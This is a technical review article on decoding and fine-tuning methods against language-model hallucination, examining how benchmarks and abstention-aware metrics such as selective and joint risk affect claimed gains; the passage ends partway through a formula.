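# Reducing hallucination in language models by decoding and fine-tuning: what the evidence shows and who sets the standard of evidence

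## What counts as hallucination and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Their sentences read well whether or not they are true, and occasionally one contains an invented date, a court case that never took place, or a detail that is not in the user's own document. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that a model states as fact although it is false or not supported by the relevant evidence. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the term to earlier research on machine translation, where it meant output that was fluent in the target language but disconnected from the source sentence.

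Some remedies for hallucination give the model search results to work from, and others check its drafts. Two kinds of method are more direct. Decoding methods change the rule that picks each next word, and fine-tuning methods train the model further on examples or rewards that favour well-supported statements. Developers of both report their success in percentages, which also depend on which source is used to judge whether a statement is true and how questions the model declined to answer are scored. Those choices have little to do with the method being tested.

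### How a model produces text

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

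Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about one time in three. A setting called temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw by dividing the logits. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new logits for the next position. Ordinary generation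 never revises earlier tokens, so an early mistake stays in the context of everything that follows, an effect Brunello lists as snowballing.

None of these numbers is the probability that a statement is true. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then gives "Darwin" a high probability after "Charles", because its training made that continuation likely. When a popular falsehood is the likely continuation, the model produces it in the same way.

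The logits come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the weights stay fixed while a model is in use, so the same model can run with greedy decoding or with sampling. A decoding method modifies the logits or the probabilities during generation, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes, and switching it off restores the old behaviour. In the toy case, a decoding method might lower the score of "all" until "the" scores higher.

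Fine-tuning achieves the same result by changing the weights, so that the model computes different logits. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. Its penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Instruction tuning repeats this on pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected, and rewards the model for producing responses like the accepted one. Fine-tuning against hallucination adds more training of the last two kinds. Its effects persist in every later conversation, including those on subjects the trainers never considered. By contrast, writing a better prompt changes only the text that the model reads.

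### Factuality and faithfulness

We can judge whether decoding or fine-tuning has worked only if we know which statements were hallucinations. Huang (2026) opens *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* with an example that shows why this is hard. A passage names a former office-holder, and a user asks who holds the office today.

Faithfulness is agreement with the document or input that the model received, and factuality is agreement with the world. Suppose a model is asked who directs an institute and is given a passage from 2019 that names Ruiz, but Okafor took over in 2024. The answer "Ruiz" would be faithful but factually wrong, while "Okafor" would be factually correct but unfaithful, because nothing in the passage supports it.

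Which answer is wrong depends on the request, even when the passage and the two candidate names stay the same. If a user asks for a one-sentence summary of the passage, the model should answer "Ruiz directs the institute", and naming Okafor would add information that is not in the passage. If the user asks who runs the institute today, the model should correct the passage and answer Okafor. If the user asks who the director is according to the document, the model should answer "according to the document, Ruiz". That answer is both faithful to the document and true, because the document does name Ruiz. An evaluator who saw only the output could not tell which of these answers was a hallucination.

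The usual classifications leave this ambiguity in place. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. In their example, naming "Charles Dickens" as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* contradicts the reference text. Naming the correct author but adding that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" goes beyond the text, though they acknowledge that the addition may well be accurate. It would count as an error of faithfulness but quite possibly not of factuality. Brunello observes that faithfulness and factuality may coincide, depending on what serves as the "fact". For example, they coincide when a company tells its chatbot to treat the staff handbook as the truth, as long as the handbook is up to date.

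Factuality is also hard to judge because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, there is no authoritative source of knowledge, and it is hard to choose the right source for a given prompt. They count any statement that no available source confirms or refutes as a hallucination, to have a clear and workable standard. They also report the objection that it seems odd to call a model's idea for a research paper a hallucination because it can't be verified. Their convention is reasonable, but a different one would yield different error rates from the same text.

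### What the benchmarks count

Experiments on decoding and fine-tuning have relied heavily on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA (2021), FActScore (2023) and LongFact (2024). The scores below describe only the models that the benchmarks' creators first tested, which are now several generations old. The benchmarks still matter because most claims that a method reduces hallucination are based on scores from one of them or from a similar benchmark.

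Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. Some people would answer these questions falsely because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version explained what a mirror is, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

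Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The person who served as the human baseline scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative than smaller ones.

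The two scores can also move in opposite directions when a method improves their combination. Huang reports such a case for DoLa, a decoding method that compares predictions from different layers of the same model. On a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so whether DoLa improved the model depends on how much a false answer harms the user.

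A one-sentence answer can be simply right or wrong, but a biography of 150 words usually mixes the two. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that mixture even inside single sentences, in about 40% of those that ChatGPT wrote. They accordingly break each response into atomic claims, statements short enough for a checker to judge one at a time, and look each claim up in a chosen source. With $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims, the score of a response is its precision:

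$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $P$ over the prompts to which it responded. Refusals drop out of the calculation.

Min and colleagues score a claim only against a named source, which they argue should be one that end users consider trustworthy. They chose Wikipedia and paid annotators to check biographies of 183 people against it. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. A claim marked "unsupported" is not necessarily false, as they found when they inspected 30 such claims by PerplexityAI. Annotators had judged seven of the 30 on the basis of the whole page, often because it didn't mention something that it should have mentioned if it were true, such as the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. In three other cases the annotators had made a mistake, and in one Wikipedia was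 itself inconsistent and wrong. These cases don't invalidate FActScore, but they show that it measures agreement with Wikipedia, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits lowers the score.

The score also rests on assumptions that fit biographies better than most other writing. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates them: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, all claims count equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Under equal weighting, a correct hospital address offsets a wrong drug dose. Song, Kim and Iyyer add in *VeriScore* that the method assumes every claim is verifiable, so it poorly suits the many tasks whose answers also contain advice or opinion.

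Precision doesn't account for how many claims a model makes. In Min and colleagues' results, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca produced 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46. That works out to roughly seven supported claims and ten unsupported ones from Alpaca, against 18 and 28 from Vicuna. A reader who wants to learn about the person would probably prefer Vicuna's biography, while a reader who will repeat every line in public would prefer Alpaca's.

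A model can therefore raise its FActScore by stopping early. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims, and the source supports 16 of the first 20 and four of the last ten. Its precision is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Dropping the last ten claims raises precision to 80%, but the reader loses four supported claims. This example is invented, but Min and colleagues did find markedly lower precision towards the end of responses. They suspected that this was because models see the basic facts about a person more often in training, and because early errors lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the explanations against each other and found that the main cause was exhaustion, in which the model runs out of facts it holds reliably and continues with less reliable ones. If that is right, shortening answers raises precision quite dependably,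 and a training method that happens to shorten answers will appear to make them more accurate.

LongFact, a collection of prompts on 38 topics that ask for as much detail as possible, comes with a measure that also credits the number of supported claims. Researchers on fine-tuning have taken it up; *FactAlign* (2024), for instance, reports it next to FActScore's precision. The measure sets a target of $K$ supported claims, defines recall as the share of the target that the response reaches, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

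$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The choice of $K$ can change which answer scores higher. At $K = 100$, a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.16 and a long one with 60 out of 80 scores 0.67. At $K = 10$, the short answer scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.86. The evaluator has to set $K$ by judging how much a reader wants to know.

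### Coverage and risk

The same trade between saying more and being right arises for whole questions, and there an older field has exact terms for it. A classifier with a "reject option" may decline to classify a difficult case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970, who derived the best rule for weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought it to modern image classifiers, and their definitions carry over to language models with little change. A model that declines to answer abstains. Write "ans" for the event that the model answers and "err" for the event that its answer is wrong. Then

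$$C = \Pr(\text{ans}), \qquad R_{\text{sel}} = \Pr(\text{err} \mid \text{ans}), \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = \Pr(\text{ans and err}) = C \cdot R_{\text{sel}}$$

Coverage $C$ is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and joint risk is the share of all submitted questions that the model answers incorrectly. In papers, "hallucination rate" often means joint risk.

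Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 40 wrong, while model B answers 70 and gets 15 wrong. The last row of the table shows the expected result of withholding 30 of model A's answers at random.

| | Answered | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 40% | 40% |
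| Model B | 70 | 15 | 55 | 0.70 | 21.4% | 15% |
| Model A, 30 answers withheld at random | 70 | 28 | 42 | 0.70 | 40% | 28% |

Model B has the lower risk on both measures, but it gives five fewer correct answers. The random version of model A is more instructive, because its joint risk drops by 12 percentage points even though neither its answers nor its decisions about when to answer have improved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, make this point against studies that report only a hallucination rate. Selective risk reveals the lack of improvement, since it stays at 40%.

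A model can keep its selective risk low by answering only the easiest questions. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a joint risk of 0.05%, against 8% for the second, but it answers just under 5% of all questions correctly, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at judging when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They argue that the fair test is to compare the models' selective risk at the same coverage.

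Even at equal coverage, a lower risk can come from two places: better answers, or a better choice of which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an identity. Let $r_0$ be the error rate before any abstention, $G_{\text{ans}}$ the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Then

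$$R_{\text{sel}} = \frac{r_0}{C} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-C}{C}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

If model B is model A with a filter on top, then $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero. The filter withheld 30 answers, of which 25 were wrong and five right, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 25/30, or 83%. Withholding answers at random would have given 40%. The formula gives 0.571 − 0.357 = 0.214, the figure in the table. But the 15 errors alone do not prove that model B has a good filter. Further training might have taught it more correct answers, with the abstentions placed no better than chance. A claim that a fine-tuning method "reduces hallucination" could describe either case.

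A model can also abstain from only part of an answer. Huang gives the example of a document that says where an event took place but not when. A model that gives only the location conveys more than one that refuses the question, but a refusal rate computed over whole answers cannot show the difference. Evaluators can measure coverage and risk for individual claims as well as for questions, provided they record what the model left out.

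The obvious remedy is to report several numbers together. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims per response alongside FActScore. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of a prompting method, reports accuracy on answered questions, coverage and hallucination rate. Ranking methods by a single number requires assigning a value to abstention, and Zhang and colleagues show that the common scores already imply one. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate places it exactly halfway between the two.

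Chow's rule requires someone to specify how bad an error is compared with declining to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that people can do this in many applications, such as judging how bad it is for an autopilot to disengage unnecessarily. They proposed that the user instead choose a tolerable error rate. An algorithm then finds a confidence threshold that meets this rate with high probability and tries to keep coverage high. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability, counting a classification as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. At that threshold, the network classified almost 60% of the images and declined the rest.

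## Contrastive decoding: choosing words by comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding changes a model's answers, whereas a confidence threshold such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's only withholds some of them. At each position it compares two predictions of the next token, one weaker than the other, and favours tokens that have a higher probability in the stronger prediction than in the weaker one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues named the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). They wanted to fix two faults of ordinary decoding other than hallucination. Searching for the most probable text tends to produce short and repetitive passages, and sampling tends to drift off the topic.

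They observed that these faults are worse in small models than in large ones. When both models rate a repetitive token highest, the large model often gives it less probability, leaving some for better continuations. So they ran a large and a small model on the same text, for instance OPT-13B with 13 billion parameters and OPT-125M with 125 million, and subtracted the small model's log-probability for each token from the large model's. In their opening example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model tends to repeat them. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction strongly favours it.

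In a 2022 study using models that are now obsolete, human raters comparing texts for coherence preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard form of random sampling. The study measured fluency, coherence and variety of wording, but not whether the text was true. Other researchers later applied the idea to hallucination, mostly keeping the formula but replacing the small model with something else.

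### The score and the plausibility constraint

Huang writes the score that many of these methods share as

$$s(w) = a \log p_{\text{main}}(w) - b \log p_{\text{ref}}(w)$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, $p_{\text{main}}$ is the main prediction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference prediction that the method subtracts, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Li and colleagues set both weights to 1, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Others set $a = 1 + \alpha$ and $b = \alpha$, which is the definition *Beyond Tokens* uses. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens the contrast.

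Take a model that has to complete "The capital of Washington State is". The right answer is Olympia, but Seattle is the better-known city. Suppose the main prediction gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.40, while the reference gives them 0.45 and 0.10. (The probabilities are invented.) Greedy decoding on the main prediction picks Seattle. With both weights at 1, the scores are

$$s(\text{Seattle}) = \log\frac{0.50}{0.45} \approx 0.11, \qquad s(\text{Olympia}) = \log\frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx 1.39$$

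and Olympia wins. If these were the only two candidates, softmax would turn the scores into probabilities of 0.22 and 0.78.

A third token that makes no sense here might have a probability of 0.001 in the main prediction and 0.00001 in the reference. Its ratio would be 100 and its score 4.61, higher than either city's. Ratios between tiny probabilities are often large without being meaningful. This happened in Li and colleagues' Hawaii example, where the token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of all, with a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ in the large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ in the small one.

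Their remedy is the plausibility constraint, which allows only tokens that the main prediction already finds fairly likely:

$$V = \{\, w : p_{\text{main}}(w) \ge \beta \max_{v} p_{\text{main}}(v) \,\}$$

They used 0.1 for the parameter written here as $\beta$. In the example the most likely token has a probability of 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05. Both cities pass and the stray token does not.

The constraint also keeps tokens that are easy to predict. The tokenizer in Li and colleagues' experiments splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast is close to zero and almost any other token could score higher. But no other token has even a tenth of that probability, so "orn" is the only candidate left.

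Both parameters can change the answer. With $\beta$ at 0.9, the cut-off rises to 0.45, which excludes Olympia, so the model answers Seattle whatever the reference prediction is. In the version with $\alpha$, Olympia overtakes Seattle only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.17. Developers pick these values, usually by trying a few on a benchmark, although a provider could in principle let users set the strength of the contrast.

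The calculation compares two predictions without checking either against the facts. If the two names in the example were swapped, the main prediction would give Olympia 0.50 and Seattle 0.40, the reference would give them 0.45 and 0.10, and the same arithmetic would replace the correct answer, Olympia, with Seattle. Contrastive decoding can reduce hallucination only if true tokens gain more than false ones between the reference and the main prediction, which depends on what the reference lacks.

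### Leaving out the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run one model twice, once with a document in its prompt and once without. The run without the document serves as the reference. Their method, context-aware decoding or CAD, therefore favours tokens that became more likely because of the document:

$$p(w) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}(w)\big]$$

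The $z$ are logits, which differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that softmax cancels, so this formula is equivalent to the score above. If the document does not affect the prediction, the two sets of logits are equal and CAD reduces to ordinary decoding.

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is meant for cases where a model answers from what it learned in training despite being given a text that says otherwise. In one example, LLaMA, Meta's open model from early 2023, was given a text stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The MemoTrap dataset tests for the same weakness with instructions such as writing a quotation that begins "Better late than" and ends in the word "early". On LLaMA-30B, CAD raised the share of correct endings from 25.8% to 50.6%.

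It also helped with summaries. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the same model's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of agreement between a summary and its article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. On a second news dataset, XSum, it rose from 47.7 to 66.4. These are gains in faithfulness, because FactKB compares the summary with the article, although Shi and colleagues call them gains in factuality.

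The largest relative gain came on NQ-Swap, where LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Each NQ-Swap question comes with a supporting document in which the correct name has been replaced with a random one, and an answer counts as right if it repeats the replacement. The higher score is a success for anyone who wants the model to follow the document, but nearly all the additional "correct" answers are factually false.

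For example, suppose a passage wrongly names Spokane as the capital of Washington. The model gives Olympia a probability of 0.50 and Spokane 0.40 with the passage, and 0.60 and 0.01 without it. Greedy decoding with the passage still picks Olympia, the correct answer. CAD with $\alpha = 1$, the value Shi and colleagues used for conflicts between document and memory, scores each token by dividing the square of its probability with the passage by its probability without it. Olympia scores 0.42 and Spokane scores 16, so CAD picks Spokane. Huang similarly notes that when a passage contains a wrong date, the token that loses the most probability when the passage is removed may be that date, because the model had no other reason to expect it.

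CAD therefore makes sense when the user has already decided that the document is authoritative. Shi and colleagues write of overriding a model's memory with "reliable and trusted information", but the formula has no term for reliability. Huang recommends testing such methods on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer, but NQ-Swap covers only one of these.

### Contrasting layers: DoLa

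*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) needs no document because it takes the reference prediction from an earlier layer of the same model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B) and normally converts only the last layer's output into logits. The same conversion also works on earlier layers, because each layer makes only a gradual change to the previous layer's output. DoLa subtracts the earlier layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's, with both weights at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1.

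In their illustrative Olympia example, Seattle has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically, while Olympia's probability grows towards the top. They argue that the upper layers add factual knowledge, and they looked for signs of this in LLaMA-7B. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing up to the last few layers. Its predictions for words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers.

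The best layer for comparison should therefore vary from token to token. DoLa picks the one whose prediction $Q$ differs most from the final prediction $P$, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measure is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. DoLa searches only one range of layers. To choose it, Chuang and colleagues divide the model's layers into two to four ranges, try each on validation questions with known answers, and keep the best. The highest range worked best for TruthfulQA, while the lowest generally worked best for FACTOR, a test in which the model must recognise the true continuation of a paragraph, and for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. DoLa requires no training, but choosing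 the range requires some labelled examples that resemble the intended use.

The benefit of choosing a layer for each token is less clear. Choosing layers at random lowered LLaMA-13B's score on news items in FACTOR from 61.1% to 53.8%, whereas DoLa raised it to 62.5%, so a bad choice does harm. But in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa's choice was nearly fixed on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, where it picked layer 16, the lowest available, more than 80% of the time.

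#### What improved on LLaMA-33B

As the first section described, DoLa made LLaMA-33B's answers to TruthfulQA less truthful and more informative. Chuang and colleagues' full results include a column that explains this change, the share of questions to which the model replied "I have no comment". They also tested Li and colleagues' original method, with LLaMA-7B as the small model.

| LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA | True | Informative | True and informative | "I have no comment" |
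|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| Contrast with LLaMA-7B | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |

Ordinary decoding gave that reply to about 311 of the 817 questions, and DoLa gave it to about 67. The reply normally counts as true, so DoLa earned far fewer easy points for truthfulness.

Subtracting the third column from the second gives the share of answers that were informative but false, which rose from 37.3% to 43.3%. Uninformative replies fell from 31.0% to 7.6%. DoLa therefore turned a net 23.4% of the questions from evasions into answers, adding 17.4 percentage points of true answers and 6.0 points of false ones. Informative answers also became moderately more accurate, with the true share rising from 46% to 53%.

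If an evasion is worth nothing, DoLa does better unless a false answer does about three times as much harm as a true one does good. Chuang and colleagues give examples of answers that DoLa improved and one that it made worse. It changed the model's answer about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed from July 4, 1776 to the correct August 2. It also changed the answer to a question about the effects of red shoes from "I have no comment" to a claim that they make it harder to hide, which the grader marked false.

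LLaMA-33B was the exception among the four sizes tested. With DoLa, the truthfulness of LLaMA-7B, which rarely declined to answer, rose from 30.4% to 42.1%, and its informativeness rose from 96.3% to 98.3%. Both scores also rose for the 13B and 65B models, so the 33B result is not typical of DoLa's effect on this benchmark.

The 36.7% in the row for the contrast with LLaMA-7B needs correcting. It equals 81.5% multiplied by 45.0%, which is not generally the share of answers that are both true and informative. The other two rows do not follow this rule. For ordinary decoding, the product would be 43.1%, but the table gives 31.7%. If nearly all uninformative replies were true, as in those two rows, the comparable figure for the contrast would be about 27%, which is below ordinary decoding. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals came from the choice of LLaMA-7B as the reference. The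 prompt suggests "I have no comment" as a reply, and LLaMA-33B follows instructions better than LLaMA-7B, so subtracting the smaller model's predictions made that reply more likely. Contrast amplifies whatever the reference does worse, which can include following instructions as well as recalling facts.

Scoring details also affect DoLa's multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA, where the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers. On MC2, which credits the total weight placed on the true options, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6 to 63.8. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test only. With the softmax, the score was 52.2, so half of the gain came from leaving it out.

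They report that DoLa cut the score of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 335 million parameters, on FACTOR's news items from 41.0% to 22.2%. They attribute the drop to small models storing too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully. They also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model acquired in training. If a false answer becomes more probable from layer to layer, contrasting the layers makes it more probable still. Huang adds that a rise in probability across layers may reflect a fact, an instruction or "an increasingly confident mistake".

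### Subtracting a model made to hallucinate

A more direct approach is to build a reference that makes the errors we want to avoid. Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, as *DHI* (2026) describes it, typically fine-tunes a copy of the model on false statements, or prompts it to produce them, and then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original model's. A copy trained to get capitals wrong might give Seattle a probability of 0.80 and Olympia 0.05. Dividing the original model's probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 by these would give ratios of about 0.6 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, a much wider gap than the early layer produced.

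How well the method works depends on how closely the errors induced in the weak copy match the model's own. A copy trained on false biographies may be no worse than the original at chemistry. Collecting suitable falsehoods also takes a lot of work, which *DHI* avoids by training the weak copy on ordinary factual data with an altered training objective.

*HICD* (2025) needs no false data either. It weakens the model by making it spread its attention more thinly. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The method then subtracts the weakened model's prediction using the same formula as CAD. *DeCoRe* (2024) weakens the model by masking retrieval heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that fetch information from earlier in the text. Huang warns that a model weakened in such ways may have lost ordinary command of language along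 with its facts. Subtracting its prediction would then partly reward fluent wording, which the main model hardly needs help with.

*DeCoRe* reports results on TruthfulQA for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that declined 43.9% of the questions under ordinary decoding. Of the answers it gave, 60.0% were both true and informative. That rose to 62.4% with *DeCoRe* at a fixed strength and to 61.5% with a version that adjusts the strength to the model's uncertainty. With DoLa, it was 59.7% or slightly lower. The researchers caution against ranking the methods by these numbers, because the model answered a different set of questions under each method.

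Converting the figures to shares of all questions removes that difficulty. Ordinary decoding gave true and informative answers to about 33.7% of the questions and false ones to 19.3%. The fixed-strength version gave 36.3% and 19.2%, and the adjustable one 37.7% and 20.9%. So the fixed-strength version added a few useful answers with no visible increase in false ones, while the adjustable version added more useful answers but also more false ones. These gains are small compared with those in the 2023 experiments, and DoLa's gain disappeared on this model.

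### Later variants

Most later work still compares layers but changes one part of the method. SLED (2024) changes how the comparison is used. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), it compares the final logits with those of earlier layers, uses the difference to estimate which tokens the model's internal knowledge supports more strongly than its output does, and moves the final logits a small step in that direction, with the step size set by a rate parameter. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the layers, fitting a straight line to each token's logits across them and adjusting the prediction according to the trend. It reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and up to 7.3% on GSM8K.

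Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, apply contrast only at some tokens. They argue that contrast at every token disturbs the easy ones. In one of their mathematics examples, DoLa makes the model start calculating in the first sentence, where it only needed to restate the question. Their method, ActLCD, uses a small additional network to switch the contrast on or off for each token. They train this network on text in which every token is labelled for whether contrast would help. The reward is 1 point for correctly switching on and 2 for correctly staying off, and the penalty is 1 point for an unnecessary contrast and 5 for a missed one. The language model's weights stay unchanged, but ActLCD, unlike DoLa, requires training.

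Their experiments are a useful check on DoLa and SLED because they cover five small open models released in 2024. The scores in the table are truthfulness multiplied by informativeness on TruthfulQA, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, so they are not comparable with the "true and informative" column for LLaMA-33B. The last two columns give time per token relative to ordinary greedy decoding.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD | Time, DoLa | Time, ActLCD |
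|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | 27.5 | 44.7 | ×1.33 | ×1.38 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 41.9 | 57.4 | ×1.56 | ×1.62 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 57.7 | ×1.13 | ×1.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 43.4 | ×1.54 | ×1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 50.5 | ×1.02 | ×1.07 |

DoLa clearly helped three models, barely helped DeepSeek, and made GLM-4 worse, with truthfulness alone falling from 64.3% to 59.2%. SLED scored below greedy decoding on three of the five models. ActLCD scored highest on all five, but it beat greedy decoding by only 1.3 points on GLM-4. As is usual in this literature, the researchers who ran the comparison developed the winning method. They also had to adapt SLED's code for the newer models themselves.

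Long answers were harder to improve. On 120 prompts from LongFact, ActLCD raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision from 84.7% to 86.6%. DoLa raised it to 85.2%, but recall, measured against a target of 128 supported claims, fell from 92.4% to 83.7%. Judged by precision alone, DoLa would have seemed a small improvement. Accuracy in mathematics also fell in some cases, such as DeepSeek's drop from 70.4% to 66.2% on GSM8K with DoLa.

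Sakai and colleagues change how DoLa picks its layer. They look at which earlier tokens each layer attends to, instead of comparing predicted tokens. Their three rules select the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, the layer with the most widely spread attention, and the layer with the most concentrated attention. On LLaMA-7B, the rule based on concentrated attention raised MC2 to 62.8, compared with 56.5 for DoLa and 40.4 for ordinary decoding. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage over DoLa disappeared. All three rules and DoLa scored between 57.4 and 57.5, still above the 49.1 for ordinary decoding.

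Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, did badly with every version. Its accuracy on FACTOR's news items was 67.7% with ordinary decoding, 46.5% with DoLa and between 44.0% and 52.7% with the attention rules. A layer comparison tuned on one model may therefore reduce accuracy on another. All of these tests are multiple-choice, and Sakai and colleagues suggest testing free writing next. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that, in models that read images, the gains from contrastive decoding do not arise for the reason its designers give.

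Estimates of the slowdown also vary. Chuang and colleagues measured 1% to 8% for DoLa, including 6% on LLaMA-7B. Sakai and colleagues measured 24% for DoLa on the same model, and 15% to 27% for their own rules. Methods that need separate runs, such as CAD, require more computation because the model has to process the text both with and without the document. CAD also requires access to the logits, and DoLa requires access to the model's internal layers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, but a person using a commercial chatbot does not.

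### Adding the option to abstain

All of these methods still have to choose some token, even when every candidate is a guess. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, therefore bring in a prediction that favours declining. At each step the model processes the question alone, the question with a passage, and both together with an instruction to abstain if it lacks the answer. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention or CDA, averages the three sets of logits:

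$$z = w_p z_p + w_c z_c + (1 - w_p - w_c)\, z_a$$

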